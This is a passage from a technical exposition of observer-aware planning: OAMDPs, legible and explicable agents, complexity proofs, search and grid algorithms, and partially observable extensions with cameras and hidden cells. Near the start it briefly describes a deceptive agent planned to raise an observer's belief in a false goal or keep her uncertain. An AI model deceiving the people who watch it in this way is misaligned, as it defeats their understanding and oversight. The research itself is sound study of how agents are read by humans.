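Changing only the reward changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose the grid example includes a random agent, θ₀, as a third, equally likely candidate. A legible agent heading for A still steps Left. An explicable agent tries not to seem random, so its reward is −b(θ₀). It steps Up, which makes sense for both goals and lowers the belief in θ₀ to 0.22, while Left would leave it at 0.33. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, define explicability similarly and note that it makes no difference whether one hypothesis explains the behaviour or several do. A deceptive agent can maximise the belief in B or the observer's uncertainty. It could do the latter by standing still, so its reward must also count progress on the task. For an agent that aims to show its capability, the types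 are "capable" and "incapable". If R has an awkward shape that would take an incapable agent three times as much effort to pick up, a capable agent picks it up and puts it down again before starting work. Miura and Zilberstein note that it might keep doing this unless the reward also counts explicability.

### Whose belief is it?

An OAMDP isn't a POMDP either, because the agent tracks the observer's belief instead of its own. Miura and Zilberstein made the same objection to MacNally and colleagues' model. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) illustrates POMDPs with a well-known game in which a tiger is behind one door and a prize is behind another. Listening for a growl has a reward of −1, and the growl is heard from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100 and opening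 the other has a reward of 10, so with one move left the player should open a door only if at least 90% sure that the prize is behind it. The player is 85% sure after one growl and 97% sure after two from the same side.

The player in the POMDP can't predict its next belief because it doesn't know which growl it will hear. An agent in an OAMDP can calculate exactly what the observer will believe after each possible outcome. The chance of each outcome depends only on the physical state and the action, whereas in a POMDP the chance of the next observation depends on the agent's belief.

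Some versions of the POMDP come closer to accounting for an observer's changing beliefs. In an ordinary POMDP the reward must be linear in the belief, meaning an average of the rewards in each state, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that state is. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) describes the ρ-POMDP, which drops this restriction, so a designer can reward an agent for being certain, for instance when its job is to find something out.

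| | POMDP | ρ-POMDP | OAMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | The agent's | The agent's | The observer's, as the agent models it |
| Belief about | The hidden state | The hidden state | The agent's type |
| What changes it | What the agent observes | What the agent observes | What the agent visibly does |
| How the reward depends on it | Linearly | In any way | In any way |

The Euclidean distance is linear in the observer's belief with two goals, where it equals √2 × (1 − b(θ*)), but not with three. If A is the true goal and the observer gives it a probability of 0.5, the distance is 0.71 when either B or C gets all the rest, but 0.61 when they share it equally. A linear reward that gave 0.71 in the first two cases would also give 0.71 in the third.

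### The five assumptions

In the most general model of an agent and its observer, both act and reason about each other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) is such a model. Each of its states contains the physical state and a model of the other agent, which can range from a fixed rule to a rational agent with its own beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs may be about the first agent's beliefs, and so on without end. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that this nesting makes a problem that is already too large even harder to solve.

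Miura and Zilberstein prove that an I-POMDP reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions. The car and the pedestrian show what each one excludes.

1. The observer is passive, which formally means that her only action is to do nothing. This rules out a pedestrian who steps back when the car speeds up or waves it through.
2. The agent knows how the observer reasons, including what she can see and how she turns it into beliefs. This rules out a car that doesn't know whether she expects cars to stop, or whether she would take early braking as a sign that it has noticed her.
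3. The observer sees every state and action. This rules out a pedestrian who is looking at her phone, or whose view a parked van blocks. Lepers and colleagues drop this assumption.
4. The agent sees the whole physical state. This rules out a car that can't tell whether somebody is standing behind the van.
5. The reward depends only on the state, the action and the observer's belief about the agent's type. This rules out a reward for anything else on the pedestrian's mind, such as whether she thinks the road is slippery.

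The proof works forward from the first step. The car starts out knowing how the pedestrian reasons and what she initially believes. It also sees everything she sees, so after each step it can compute her new belief exactly. An I-POMDP agent normally has to spread its belief over many possible models of the other agent, but here one model has probability 1 at every step. The car only has to keep track of the physical state and the pedestrian's belief. It doesn't have to predict her decisions, because she never acts.

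The crosswalk doesn't strictly satisfy the first assumption, because pedestrians react to cars. In Miura and Zilberstein's simulation, the pedestrian moves forward with probability 0.9 at every step, whatever the car does. They admit this isn't quite true, but argue that it is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian and not the other way round.

This defence works for avoiding a collision but less well for legibility. The car slows down early so that the pedestrian will feel safe and cross, yet in the model her understanding has no effect on what she does. The designer has to decide in advance how much reward the car gets for her belief, and the car will earn it even if she has stopped to talk to a friend and doesn't intend to cross. Miura and Zilberstein acknowledge that in a full multi-agent model, an agent can choose not to be legible when legibility wouldn't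 help anyone.

The agent also can't easily check its assumption about how the observer reasons. An I-POMDP car that is unsure how the pedestrian reasons could consider several models of her and learn from her reactions which one fits, but it can't do this if she never reacts. If its model of her is wrong, the car will keep estimating that her belief is improving while she remains confused.

The usual Bayesian observer also reasons to a fixed depth, which Miura and Zilberstein describe in levels. At level 0 is an imagined agent that pursues its goal without knowing that anyone is watching. The observer, at level 1, interprets the behaviour she sees as that of such an agent. The legible agent is at level 2, because it plans for an observer at level 1. The definition of an OAMDP also allows deeper reasoning. B could describe an observer at level 3, who expects the agent to be legible, and the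 agent would then plan at level 4. Research on language suggests that people may interpret each other in the way a level 3 observer does. In the Rational Speech Act model, a listener interprets an utterance by asking why a speaker who wanted to be understood would have chosen it. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to signalling between people and AI assistants in changing environments.

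The observer's level matters even on the grid, where an observer at level 1 learns nothing from a step Up. An observer at level 3 expects an agent heading for A to step Left and one heading for B to step Right, so an agent that steps Up simply because it is efficient would confuse her.

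## How hard is it to compute a legible policy?

Computing the most legible policy can be very hard even when the task itself is easy. If an agent on the grid only has to reach A, a planner needs to find one action for each cell. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), an overview of planning under uncertainty, reports that a planner can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time. The time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so a bigger grid takes longer but stays manageable.

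An OAMDP with a Bayesian observer is an MDP if the state includes the observer's belief, but it can have very many states. If an agent on the grid steps Left twice and then Up twice, it reaches (−2,2) and the observer's belief in A is 0.99. If it steps Up twice and then Left twice, it reaches the same cell but the belief is 0.98, so a planner has to treat these as two different states. If actions can slip to either side, each of the four actions has three possible outcomes, which gives 12 branches at every step and about 62 billion histories after ten steps. In the worst case, each history leaves the observer with a different belief.

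### The decision problem

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. Miura and Zilberstein therefore ask whether a given OAMDP has a history-dependent policy that earns an expected reward of at least K over H steps. They assume a Bayesian observer and prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. The terms they use are:

- PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
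- A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE.
- NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-hard or NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think that none exists.

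The problem is in PSPACE if the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem and the reward can be computed with polynomial memory. A planner can then explore the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and a few running totals. Solving an I-POMDP, the general model in which agents reason about each other, seems to take doubly exponential time.

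### How a belief can store information

Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard by showing that an OAMDP can encode another PSPACE-hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula with "for every" and "there is" is true. For example, let x and y each be true or false. The formula "for every x there is a y such that x = y" is true, because y can always match x. The formula "there is an x such that for every y, x = y" is false, because no single x matches both values of y.

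The reduction turns the formula into a game that sets one variable at a time. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable, and a coin flip sets each "for every" variable. At the end, the agent earns 1 if the values satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. If the formula is true, the agent can guarantee a reward of 1 whatever the coin does. In the false example, the agent has to choose x before the coin sets y, so it wins only half the time. Some policy therefore has an expected reward of at least 1 exactly when the formula is true.

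The state of the game only shows the latest variable and its value, so an ordinary reward couldn't check the whole formula at the end. In an OAMDP, the observer's belief can store the earlier values. The proof uses one type of agent for each variable, and the observer assumes that an agent of that type never lets its variable be false. If the variable turns out to be false, Bayes' rule lowers her belief in that type to 0, where it stays. Her belief in another type, "unfinished", drops to 0 when the game ends, and a spare type lets the probabilities still add up to 1. The table shows a game for the true formula, assuming that the remaining events are equally likely under each type.

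| Event | Type for x | Type for y | Unfinished | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The coin makes x false | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The agent makes y false | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The game ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reward depends only on which beliefs are 0. Here both variables are false, so x = y and the agent earns 1.

This proof shows that no method can solve every OAMDP in polynomial time unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time. It doesn't show that typical legibility problems are hard. The construction needs as many types as the formula has variables, and it depends on the observer treating some events as impossible. A softmax observer never rules out an action, so the proof doesn't directly apply when such an observer considers two goals and the transitions are the same under both.

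Many histories can also lead to the same belief. While the agent on the grid stays between the two goals' columns and below the goals, Up and Down don't change the observer's belief, and each Right cancels out a Left. Ignoring the small effect of slips on the Q-values, ten steps there can produce only 21 different beliefs.

### Simpler policies are also hard to find

A stationary policy is much shorter to write down than a history-dependent one, but Miura and Zilberstein prove that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard, even when every action has a deterministic outcome.

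This proof uses a logic problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false values for the variables makes every clause true. The agent goes through the clauses in order, choosing a value each time a variable appears, and moves on once the clause is true. It could make x true in one clause and false in another, so the observer's belief stores every choice, and the agent earns a reward only if its choices are consistent.

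In this construction, the agent reaches each decision at most once, so remembering its history wouldn't help. History-dependent policies are therefore just as hard to find, and the difficulty doesn't depend on chance.

Classical planning, which MacNally and colleagues use, is hard even without an observer. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that it is PSPACE-complete, because a few facts can describe a huge number of states. For example, twenty facts that can each be true or false describe over a million states. Miura and Zilberstein's results are for problems that list every state explicitly. An ordinary MDP would be easy to solve in that form, so the extra difficulty comes from the observer.

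### Why the usual methods don't work

Value iteration is a standard method for solving MDPs. It stores an estimate of each state's value and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′.

The planner stops when the estimates barely change, then chooses the best action in each state. This works only if the reward depends on nothing but the current state and action, and in an OAMDP it also depends on the past. For example, when the agent is at (0,1), the observer's belief in A is 0.50 if the agent stepped Up to get there, but 0.88 if it tried to step Left and slipped. With the reward from the legible MDP, stepping Left next earns about −0.17 in the first case and −0.03 in the second, so no single value for that cell is right.

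Adding the belief to the state solves this problem but creates infinitely many possible states. POMDP planners also have to deal with infinitely many beliefs, and they do so by storing the value as a set of linear functions of the belief, called α-vectors. In the tiger game, let p be the probability that the prize is on the left. With one move remaining, opening the left door is worth 110p − 100, opening the right door is worth 10 − 110p, and listening is worth −1. The best value at each p is the highest of these three lines. Longer games have more lines, but the value is still their maximum, so it is convex, meaning that the value midway between two beliefs is never above the average of their values.

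Legibility breaks this rule on the grid. With one step left, Left is the best action whatever the observer believes. Its value is −0.78, −0.17 and −0.02 when her belief in A is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The middle value is higher than the average of the outer two, −0.40, so no set of α-vectors can reproduce these values exactly.

With two goals, the reward is linear in the belief but the value is still curved, so nonlinear rewards can't be the only reason POMDP methods fail, as Miura and Zilberstein suggest. In a POMDP, the agent weights each possible next belief by the probability it assigns to the matching observation, which cancels out the curve that Bayes' rule would otherwise produce. The legible agent knows its own goal and has no such weights to apply, so the curve remains.

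Fehr, Buffet and colleagues note that researchers have extended the straight-line approach to rewards that are convex in the belief, but this doesn't help with legibility either. The legible agent's reward is minus the belief's distance from the truth. That distance is convex, so with three or more goals the reward is concave rather than convex.

### Searching forward from the start

Miura and Zilberstein therefore turned to methods that search the tree of possible histories. The tree alternates between points where the agent chooses an action and points where the outcome is random. A policy needs only one action at each choice point but must cover every outcome that could follow.

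AO* starts at the root and repeatedly extends the part of the tree that looks best. It estimates the value of branches it hasn't explored, and if those estimates are never too pessimistic, the policy it returns is optimal. For legibility, zero is always a safe estimate because rewards are negative distances and so can't be positive. Suppose AO* is planning five steps on the grid and has already found the sideways route, which earns −0.23. Stepping Up first earns −0.71 immediately, and later rewards can't raise that total, so AO* can ignore all 256 ways of continuing after Up. If the first few actions all earn similar rewards, it can't rule out much and has to search far more of the tree.

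Miura and Zilberstein found it hard to design good estimates that would suit different kinds of observer-aware behaviour, so they used none.

UCT explores the tree through random simulations. At each choice, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + C √(2 ln N / n),

where Q is the action's estimated value, N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that tried this action here, and C sets how much the planner explores. With N = 100 and C = 1, an action that the planner has tried 90 times gets a bonus of 0.32, and one it has tried 10 times gets 0.96. This leads UCT to keep testing neglected actions while spending most of its time on promising ones.

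When UCT reaches a new node in the search tree, it estimates the node's value by running a base policy from there. Miura and Zilberstein used the optimal policy for the original task, which ignores the observer, as the base policy and averaged ten runs. With enough simulations, UCT finds the optimal legible policy, but no fixed number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough.

### Tests on mazes, blocks and crosswalks

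The 2021 tests covered three domains, with a limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory for each problem. In the maze, an agent with nine actions can veer off course, and the observer sees only where it ends up, so she must consider every action that could have taken it there. The blocks tests included spelling ARMS or RAMS, and combining showing capability with being explicable.

In the crosswalk tests, a car has 31 possible positions and five speeds, and a pedestrian has 11 positions, which gives only 1,705 physical states. One test used the aware or unaware car described earlier. In the other, the observer doesn't know whether the crosswalk is close to the pedestrian or further away. The car knows the crosswalk is further away and shows this by accelerating, which would be inefficient if it had to stop soon.

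Miura and Zilberstein report the following results:

- AO* failed to find a policy within the limits for some problems, namely legibility in the maze and the aware or unaware car.
- AO* did better with the blocks, where it could ignore a large part of the tree.
- UCT improved on the base policy in every problem but one. The exception was explicability in the maze, where the base policy was already optimal.
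- Planning further ahead usually made problems harder. It didn't for the combined blocks test or for the close or far crosswalk, because the agent had already changed the observer's belief enough in the first few steps.

The maze may be hard for AO* because early moves there reveal little about the agent's goal. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, an agent heading for A moves south with a probability of about 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for an agent heading for B. Even an observer who saw the attempted move would raise her belief in A only from 0.50 to about 0.62. As a result, many openings earn similar rewards.

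These results show that approximate planning is feasible for small problems. But where AO* failed, there is no optimal value for comparison, so it isn't clear how far UCT's policy is from optimal. The planning times also exclude computing the Q-values for every state, action and type, which takes little time with two types and 1,705 states but would matter more in larger problems.

Letting the agent send messages makes the search bigger. A car with five ways to change its speed and three signals, for instance, has 15 combinations to consider at every step. Miura and Zilberstein later showed that planning with explicit messages is also intractable in the worst case. To reduce the work, they split physical actions and messages during planning, and report that this was effective in their experiments.

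### Rounding the observer's belief

Another approach is to make the number of beliefs finite. Miura and colleagues do this in Grid-VI, a version of value iteration that divides the observer's possible beliefs into a regular grid. With two goals, her belief is a single number, so a spacing of 0.1 gives 11 grid points. The crosswalk would then have 18,755 pairs of physical state and belief, few enough for value iteration. The number of grid points rises quickly with the number of goals.

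Grid methods also exist for POMDPs. Bonet describes one that gets within any chosen distance of the optimal value, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of states because the agent's belief is a probability distribution over all of them. An OAMDP agent can see the physical state, so its planner only needs a grid over the observer's beliefs about the agent's type.

Rounding can erase small changes in belief. If β is 0.05, one step Left raises the belief in A from 0.50 to 0.525, and a planner that rounds to the nearest 0.1 puts it back to 0.50. Ten such steps would raise the belief to 0.73 without rounding, but the planner would keep it at 0.50.

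One remedy is to interpolate, which means estimating a value from the grid points on either side. For a belief of 0.525, the planner would add three quarters of the value at 0.5 to one quarter of the value at 0.6. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) interpolates in a planning problem unrelated to legibility, where the agent tracks two beliefs. A grid spacing of 0.1 gave 121 combinations of beliefs, and a spacing of 0.01 gave 10,201. In the three states the paper examines, the two grids gave similar values.

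That result doesn't automatically apply to OAMDPs, whose optimal value functions can have local discontinuities, as Lepers and colleagues note. For example, suppose the true goal is A, and the observer gives B a probability of 0.99. The agent then does something that an agent pursuing A or C could do but one pursuing B could not. The observer's belief in A jumps to 1 if she gave the remaining 0.01 to A, but stays at 0 if she gave it to C. These two starting beliefs are so close that a grid with a spacing of 0.1 would round both to certainty in B, but they lead to opposite results.

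A softmax observer who expects the same transitions for every goal gives every action a nonzero probability, so these jumps don't occur. Small differences in her belief can still matter, though. If her belief in A is 0.01, three steps that are each as informative as Left raise it to 0.07, 0.36 and then 0.80. If a planner rounds 0.01 down to 0, its computed belief stays at 0 whatever the agent does.

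A finer grid reduces these errors but takes longer to solve, and value iteration spends much of that time on beliefs the observer is unlikely to hold. Miura and colleagues therefore developed a second algorithm, Grid-RTDP, which uses the same grid but concentrates on promising states. It is based on real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which simulates runs from the starting state, follows the actions that currently look best and updates the values of the states it visits. Heuristic estimates of the other states' values guide the search. Bonet and Geffner (2009) describe RTDP-Bel, a similar method for POMDPs that stores its values in a table of discretised beliefs.

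Miura and colleagues prove theoretical guarantees for both Grid-VI and Grid-RTDP. Without such guarantees, a planner that treats similar beliefs as the same could be badly wrong near a discontinuity. The researchers also found that Grid-RTDP had good anytime performance, meaning that it finds a usable policy early and improves it given more time. They describe this performance as comparable to that of the existing approach without guarantees, which appears to be UCT. On that evidence, the main reason to choose Grid-RTDP over UCT is its guarantees, because it doesn't clearly find better policies in the same time.

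## Can legibility be written as an ordinary reward?

A designer can write legibility as an ordinary reward, but only by leaving out what the observer has already seen. In a legible MDP, the planner has to track the observer's belief because the reward depends on it. Faria and colleagues proposed a reward that doesn't require this tracking in a 2022 paper, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. Their reward measures how strongly an action in a given state points to the true goal, regardless of earlier actions and states. They call an MDP with this reward a Policy Legible MDP, or PoLMDP. They tested its speed, used it to generate examples for a machine learner, and evaluated it with people.

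### The score and the algorithm

The reward compares how good an action is for the true goal with how good it is for all the candidate goals:

r_leg(s, a) = exp(β Q*(s, a | θ*)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a | θ)), summed over all candidate goals θ.

The result lies between 0 and 1. With two goals, an action that suits both equally well scores 0.5, and one that suits only the true goal scores close to 1. A planner uses the score as follows:

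1. Write one MDP for each candidate goal. They share their states, actions and transition probabilities, and differ only in their rewards.
2. Solve each of them, for instance by value iteration, and keep the Q-values.
3. Compute the score of every state-action pair for the true goal.
4. Build one more MDP with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and use the score as its reward.
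5. Solve that MDP and take the best action in each state.

Value iteration works in the last step because the reward depends only on the current state and action. With N candidate goals, the planner solves N + 1 MDPs, each the size of the original task. Miura and Zilberstein's crosswalk requires three MDPs with 1,705 states each. Adding the pedestrian's belief to the state, rounded to steps of 0.1, gives a single MDP with 18,755 states, and the planner still needs the Q-values for both types first. With ten goals, a belief grid with the same spacing has 92,378 points for every physical state, while the PoLMDP planner solves eleven MDPs of the original size.

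This is consistent with the hardness results. Finding the stationary policy that works best on an observer with a running belief is NP-hard. The PoLMDP planner finds a stationary policy quickly because it optimises the score, which is easier. The resulting policy may not be the one that works best on the observer.

The parameter β controls how sharply the score separates the goals. At β = 0 every action scores 1/N, so all policies tie. A high β can also make the scores of different steps nearly equal. On the grid with β = 2, the first step Left scores 0.98 and the second scores 0.9997, so the planner gains almost nothing from taking the second step early.

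### Scores on the two-goal grid

The table shows the scores for an agent heading for A with β = 1, in the starting cell and in the cell to its left. The last column gives a softmax observer's belief after seeing the agent's action at (−1,0), starting from a 50–50 prior.

| Action | Score at (0,0) | Score at (−1,0) | Softmax observer at (−1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Up | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
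| Down | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The scores match what a softmax observer would believe at (0,0) but not at (−1,0). At (−1,0), up scores 0.88 even though the observer learns nothing about the goal from it. It begins a shortest path to either goal, and she expects it with probability 0.44 in both cases. Down also scores 0.88, although it is a wasted step for both goals.

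The difference comes from a missing division. The softmax rule divides exp(β Q*) by its sum over all the actions available for the same goal. Call that sum Z(s, θ). It is large when goal θ is close to s. The score has no such division, and since

exp(β Q*(s, a | θ)) = P(a | s, θ) × Z(s, θ),

it equals the belief that Bayes' rule would produce if the observer's prior for each goal were proportional to Z(s, θ). At (−1,0), A is 4 steps away and B is 6, which makes Z about 7.4 times as large for A. That puts the prior for A at 0.88 before the agent has moved, and stepping Up leaves it there. So the agent earns reward for standing where A is nearer than B, as well as for choosing an informative action.

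Faria and colleagues write the score as the probability of a state-action pair given a goal. The score can't be a probability of actions, because the four scores at (0,0) add up to 2. It makes more sense as the belief of an observer who sees a snapshot of the agent's position and move, and who assumes that agents are usually near their goals.

*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, by Persiani and Hellström, uses a memoryless score that keeps the division. The score is the logarithm of the softmax observer's belief after one action, starting from a uniform prior. The agent multiplies it by a weight α and adds it to the action's Q-value. With α = 1, the values of Left and Up at (−1,0) go from a tie at −4 to −4.13 and −4.69, so the agent steps Left. The score covers only the current action, so the agent doesn't plan ahead to reach states where it could act more clearly. A PoLMDP agent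 does, because value iteration adds up the scores of later steps.

An agent can also score highly by staying nearer to A than to B, without ever reaching A. From every cell in A's column, B is 4 steps further away than A. Once the agent is in that column, Up, Down and Left all score 0.98, so the score doesn't favour moving up to A. This depends on how the designer defines the goals. If each goal instead gives a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no step penalties, Up at (−2,0) scores 0.57 and Down scores 0.56, so the score weakly favours moving towards A.

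### Does the score follow from the legible MDP?

Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, presents the PoLMDP as a legible MDP with a different distance between beliefs. The reward in a legible MDP is −dist(b′, b*), where b* gives the true goal a probability of 1. Faria uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

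dist(b, b*) = ½ Σ |b(θ) − b*(θ)| = 1 − b(θ*).

(The 2022 paper prints this with a stray −1, which the thesis drops.) The reward then becomes b(θ*) − 1, the observer's belief in the true goal minus a constant.

Subtracting the constant doesn't change which policy is best if the agent keeps collecting rewards after it arrives, because every policy's value then falls by the same amount. If the task ends at the goal, the constant can change which policy is best. Without it, the five-step sideways route to A earns 4.81, and a route that wastes two extra steps in A's column earns 6.77. With 1 subtracted at every step, they earn −0.19 and −0.23, so the shorter route scores higher.

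Changing the distance alone does very little. Miura and Zilberstein used the Euclidean distance, which with two goals is always √2 times the total variation distance, so a legible MDP has the same optimal policies with either. With three goals the two can differ, because only the Euclidean distance depends on how the observer divides her remaining belief among the wrong goals. But both distances still use the observer's running belief, which the planner has to keep in the state.

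In a separate step, Faria removes the belief from the state by computing b(θ) in advance from the score formula, which replaces the observer's running belief with a fresh uniform prior at every step. Resetting the prior does not fully account for the planner's scores. After Up at (−1,0), a softmax observer with a fresh prior would be at 0.50, and the planner reaches 0.88 only because it also leaves out Z. The PoLMDP therefore follows from the legible MDP if the designer changes the distance, resets the prior and drops the division by Z. The last two changes make it easy to solve and alter what it rewards.

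### Can the planner ignore the past?

Faria and colleagues justify the reset by arguing that in an MDP "each decision step is an independent event". Faria, Melo and Paiva make the same argument in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025). Given its state and goal, the agent's next action doesn't depend on its earlier ones. But the observer doesn't know the goal, and the earlier actions are her evidence about it. On the grid, a softmax observer who is 50–50 about the goal expects a step Left with probability 0.25. After seeing one, she expects another with probability 0.40. In the 2025 experiments, a second agent uses Bayesian inference to work out the first one's objective, and the researchers count how many steps it needs. That agent uses several actions, while the reward is computed from one at a time.

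Ignoring the past can still be harmless. The table follows an agent that reaches A by stepping Left, Up, Left, Up, Up.

| Step | Score | Softmax observer, fresh prior each step | Softmax observer, running belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Up | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Up | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Up | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The score stays within about 0.01 of the running belief, while the softmax observer that starts over at every step differs from it much more. On this grid, dropping Z largely makes up for resetting the prior, because the agent's position reflects its past moves. For example, an agent that started at (0,0) and is now two columns to the left must have stepped Left at least twice.

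This works when the cost of reaching each goal from the start is the same. In Dragan and Srinivasa's path formula, the belief in a goal depends on the cost of reaching it from the agent's current position, compared with the cost of reaching it from the start. The score leaves out the cost from the start. Both goals are 5 steps from (0,0), so that cost cancels out and the formula gives exactly the values in the score column.

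The score can be badly wrong if the goals are not equally far from the start. Suppose A is at (8,0), B is at (3,1), and the agent walks right from (0,0) towards A. After three steps it is directly below B. An agent heading for B would step Up, so when the agent steps Right again, the running belief in A reaches 0.97. But the score of that step is 0.12, because the agent is still 2 steps from B and 4 from A.

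It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, a high score when the observer learns nothing. Suppose the goals are back in their usual places and the agent starts at (−1,0). If it walks straight up, each step scores 0.88, but an observer who started at 50–50 between the goals is still at 50–50 after three steps. The total score of a policy is therefore a poor measure of how well an observer understood it.

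Neither error necessarily changes what the agent does. With two goals, the score and the running belief rank the actions in each state in the same order. The action with the largest Q*(s, a | A) − Q*(s, a | B) comes first in both rankings, and Z doesn't affect the order because it is the same for every action in that state. An agent that looks one step ahead would therefore choose the same action with either.

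With three goals, the planner can choose wrongly. In the earlier example with a third goal, suppose C is at (−2,−2) instead. The agent is heading for A and has again just arrived at (0,0) from the cell below or to the right.

| Action at (0,0) | Score | Belief in A, agent came from below | Belief in A, agent came from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Up | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

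The PoLMDP agent steps Up in both cases. C is 4 steps away and A is 5, so C weighs most in the score, and Up leads away from C. Up is the right choice if the agent came from the right. If it came from below, the observer has already seen it walk away from C, and only a step Left would show her whether it is heading for A or B. Planning further ahead doesn't correct this, because the agent's next clear step takes it to (−1,1) whichever way it starts, and going Up first earns a higher score on the way.

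Some observers haven't seen the agent's earlier moves. A colleague who enters the room as the agent reaches (0,0) hasn't seen it walk away from C. A legible MDP planner that assumes she has would choose Left for an agent that came from below, although she would learn just as much from Up. The PoLMDP makes no such assumption. But if she keeps watching, she forms a belief from the agent's later moves, and the PoLMDP's score leaves that out too.

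## What changes when the observer sees only part of the behaviour?

An observer who sees only part of an agent's behaviour has to infer where the agent is as well as its goal. The agent has to plan when to be visible, and the observer can learn as much from the agent's absence from a place as from its presence. An ordinary OAMDP can't represent, for example, a supervisor who follows a robot through a few cameras. In 2025, Lepers and colleagues extended it to such cases with the partially observable OAMDP (PO-OAMDP).

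### Observations, filtering and targets

A PO-OAMDP keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an OAMDP, and changes the rest as follows:

- An observation function O(a, s′, o) gives the probability that the observer receives observation o when the agent takes action a and lands in state s′. The observation might be the agent's position, or "nothing" if the agent is out of sight.
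- The observer's belief b covers whole states. A hidden goal is simply part of the state, so a single MDP replaces the separate MDPs for each type.
- A target variable ψ = φ(s, a, s′) replaces the type. It stands for whatever the agent wants the observer to know. Because it depends on the latest transition, it can change from one step to the next.

The observer now faces a filtering problem, which means estimating a changing hidden state from a series of observations. She still expects the agent to follow a softmax policy π, and after each observation she updates her belief:

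b′(s′) ∝ Σ O(a, s′, o) T(s, a, s′) π(a | s) b(s), summed over all actions a and previous states s.

The observer considers every state the agent might have been in, works out where it would probably have gone from there, and keeps the possibilities that fit what she saw. Her belief in a goal is the total probability of the states that include it.

Suppose a screen hides every cell of the two-goal grid except (1,0). The observer knows the agent starts at (0,0), and β is 1. The agent steps Left, so the observer sees nothing. The table shows her belief afterwards.

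| Possible position | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| (−1,0) | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| (0,1) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (0,−1) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All positions | 0.63 | 0.37 |

An agent heading for B would have appeared at (1,0) with probability 0.44, and one heading for A with probability only 0.06, so the empty cell is evidence for A. A step Up would have raised the observer's belief in A just as much, because she can't tell it from a step Left. If (−1,1) is also visible and the agent appears there next, her belief in A rises to 0.88. It would be the same if she had watched both steps, because Left then Up is as strong a sign of A as Up then Left.

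If the target ψ can change over time, it can be the agent's next action, which lets the agent plan to be predictable. The observer bets on the action she thinks most likely, choosing at random if several tie, and the agent's reward is minus the probability that her bet is wrong. Suppose she sees everything and knows that the agent is going to A. At (0,0) Left and Up are equally likely, so she is wrong half the time. Once the agent is in A's column, she bets on Up and is always right. The total reward is therefore −1.0 for the sideways route and −1.5 for the upwards route.

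What the observer is meant to infer doesn't have to be about the agent. In another of Lepers and colleagues' scenarios, an agent shows an observer that certain doors are unlocked when it reappears somewhere it could only have reached through them.

### What the agent knows about the observer

The agent sees the full state, and Lepers and colleagues also assume that it knows every observation the observer has received, so it can run the same filter and compute the observer's belief exactly. This assumption is mild if observations are deterministic, since a robot that knows where the cameras are also knows when it is on camera. It is much stronger if observations are random. For example, a robot that passes a colleague who looks up half the time would have to know whether she looked up this time. Otherwise, it would need a probability distribution over her possible beliefs.

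With this assumption, the problem again becomes an MDP over pairs ⟨s, b⟩. When observations are random, one action can lead to different beliefs even if the agent reaches the same state. Lepers and colleagues prove that the decision problem stays PSPACE-complete for a Bayesian observer, so in the worst case it is no harder than the fully observed version. But the belief can be much larger. In Miura and Zilberstein's crosswalk, the pedestrian's belief is a single number, the probability that the car is aware of her. If she couldn't see the state, she might need a probability for each of 3,410 combinations of state and type.

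### Staying out of sight, or in view

Lepers and colleagues tested the model in small mazes with visible and hidden cells. The observer sees the agent's position only when it is in a visible cell, but she always notices when it reaches its goal. She knows where the agent starts and initially considers each goal equally likely. Her β is 100, but each move carries a penalty of only 0.01, so she judges wasted steps about as leniently as the β = 1 observer on the grid.

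In one small maze with three goals, the observer can see only one row. The observer would expect an agent heading for the middle goal to enter that row at cell (D,3). An agent heading for the left goal stays out of (D,3), so the observer's belief in the middle goal falls before the agent comes into view. The agent then appears at (C,3), visibly moves left to (B,3), and continues to its goal.

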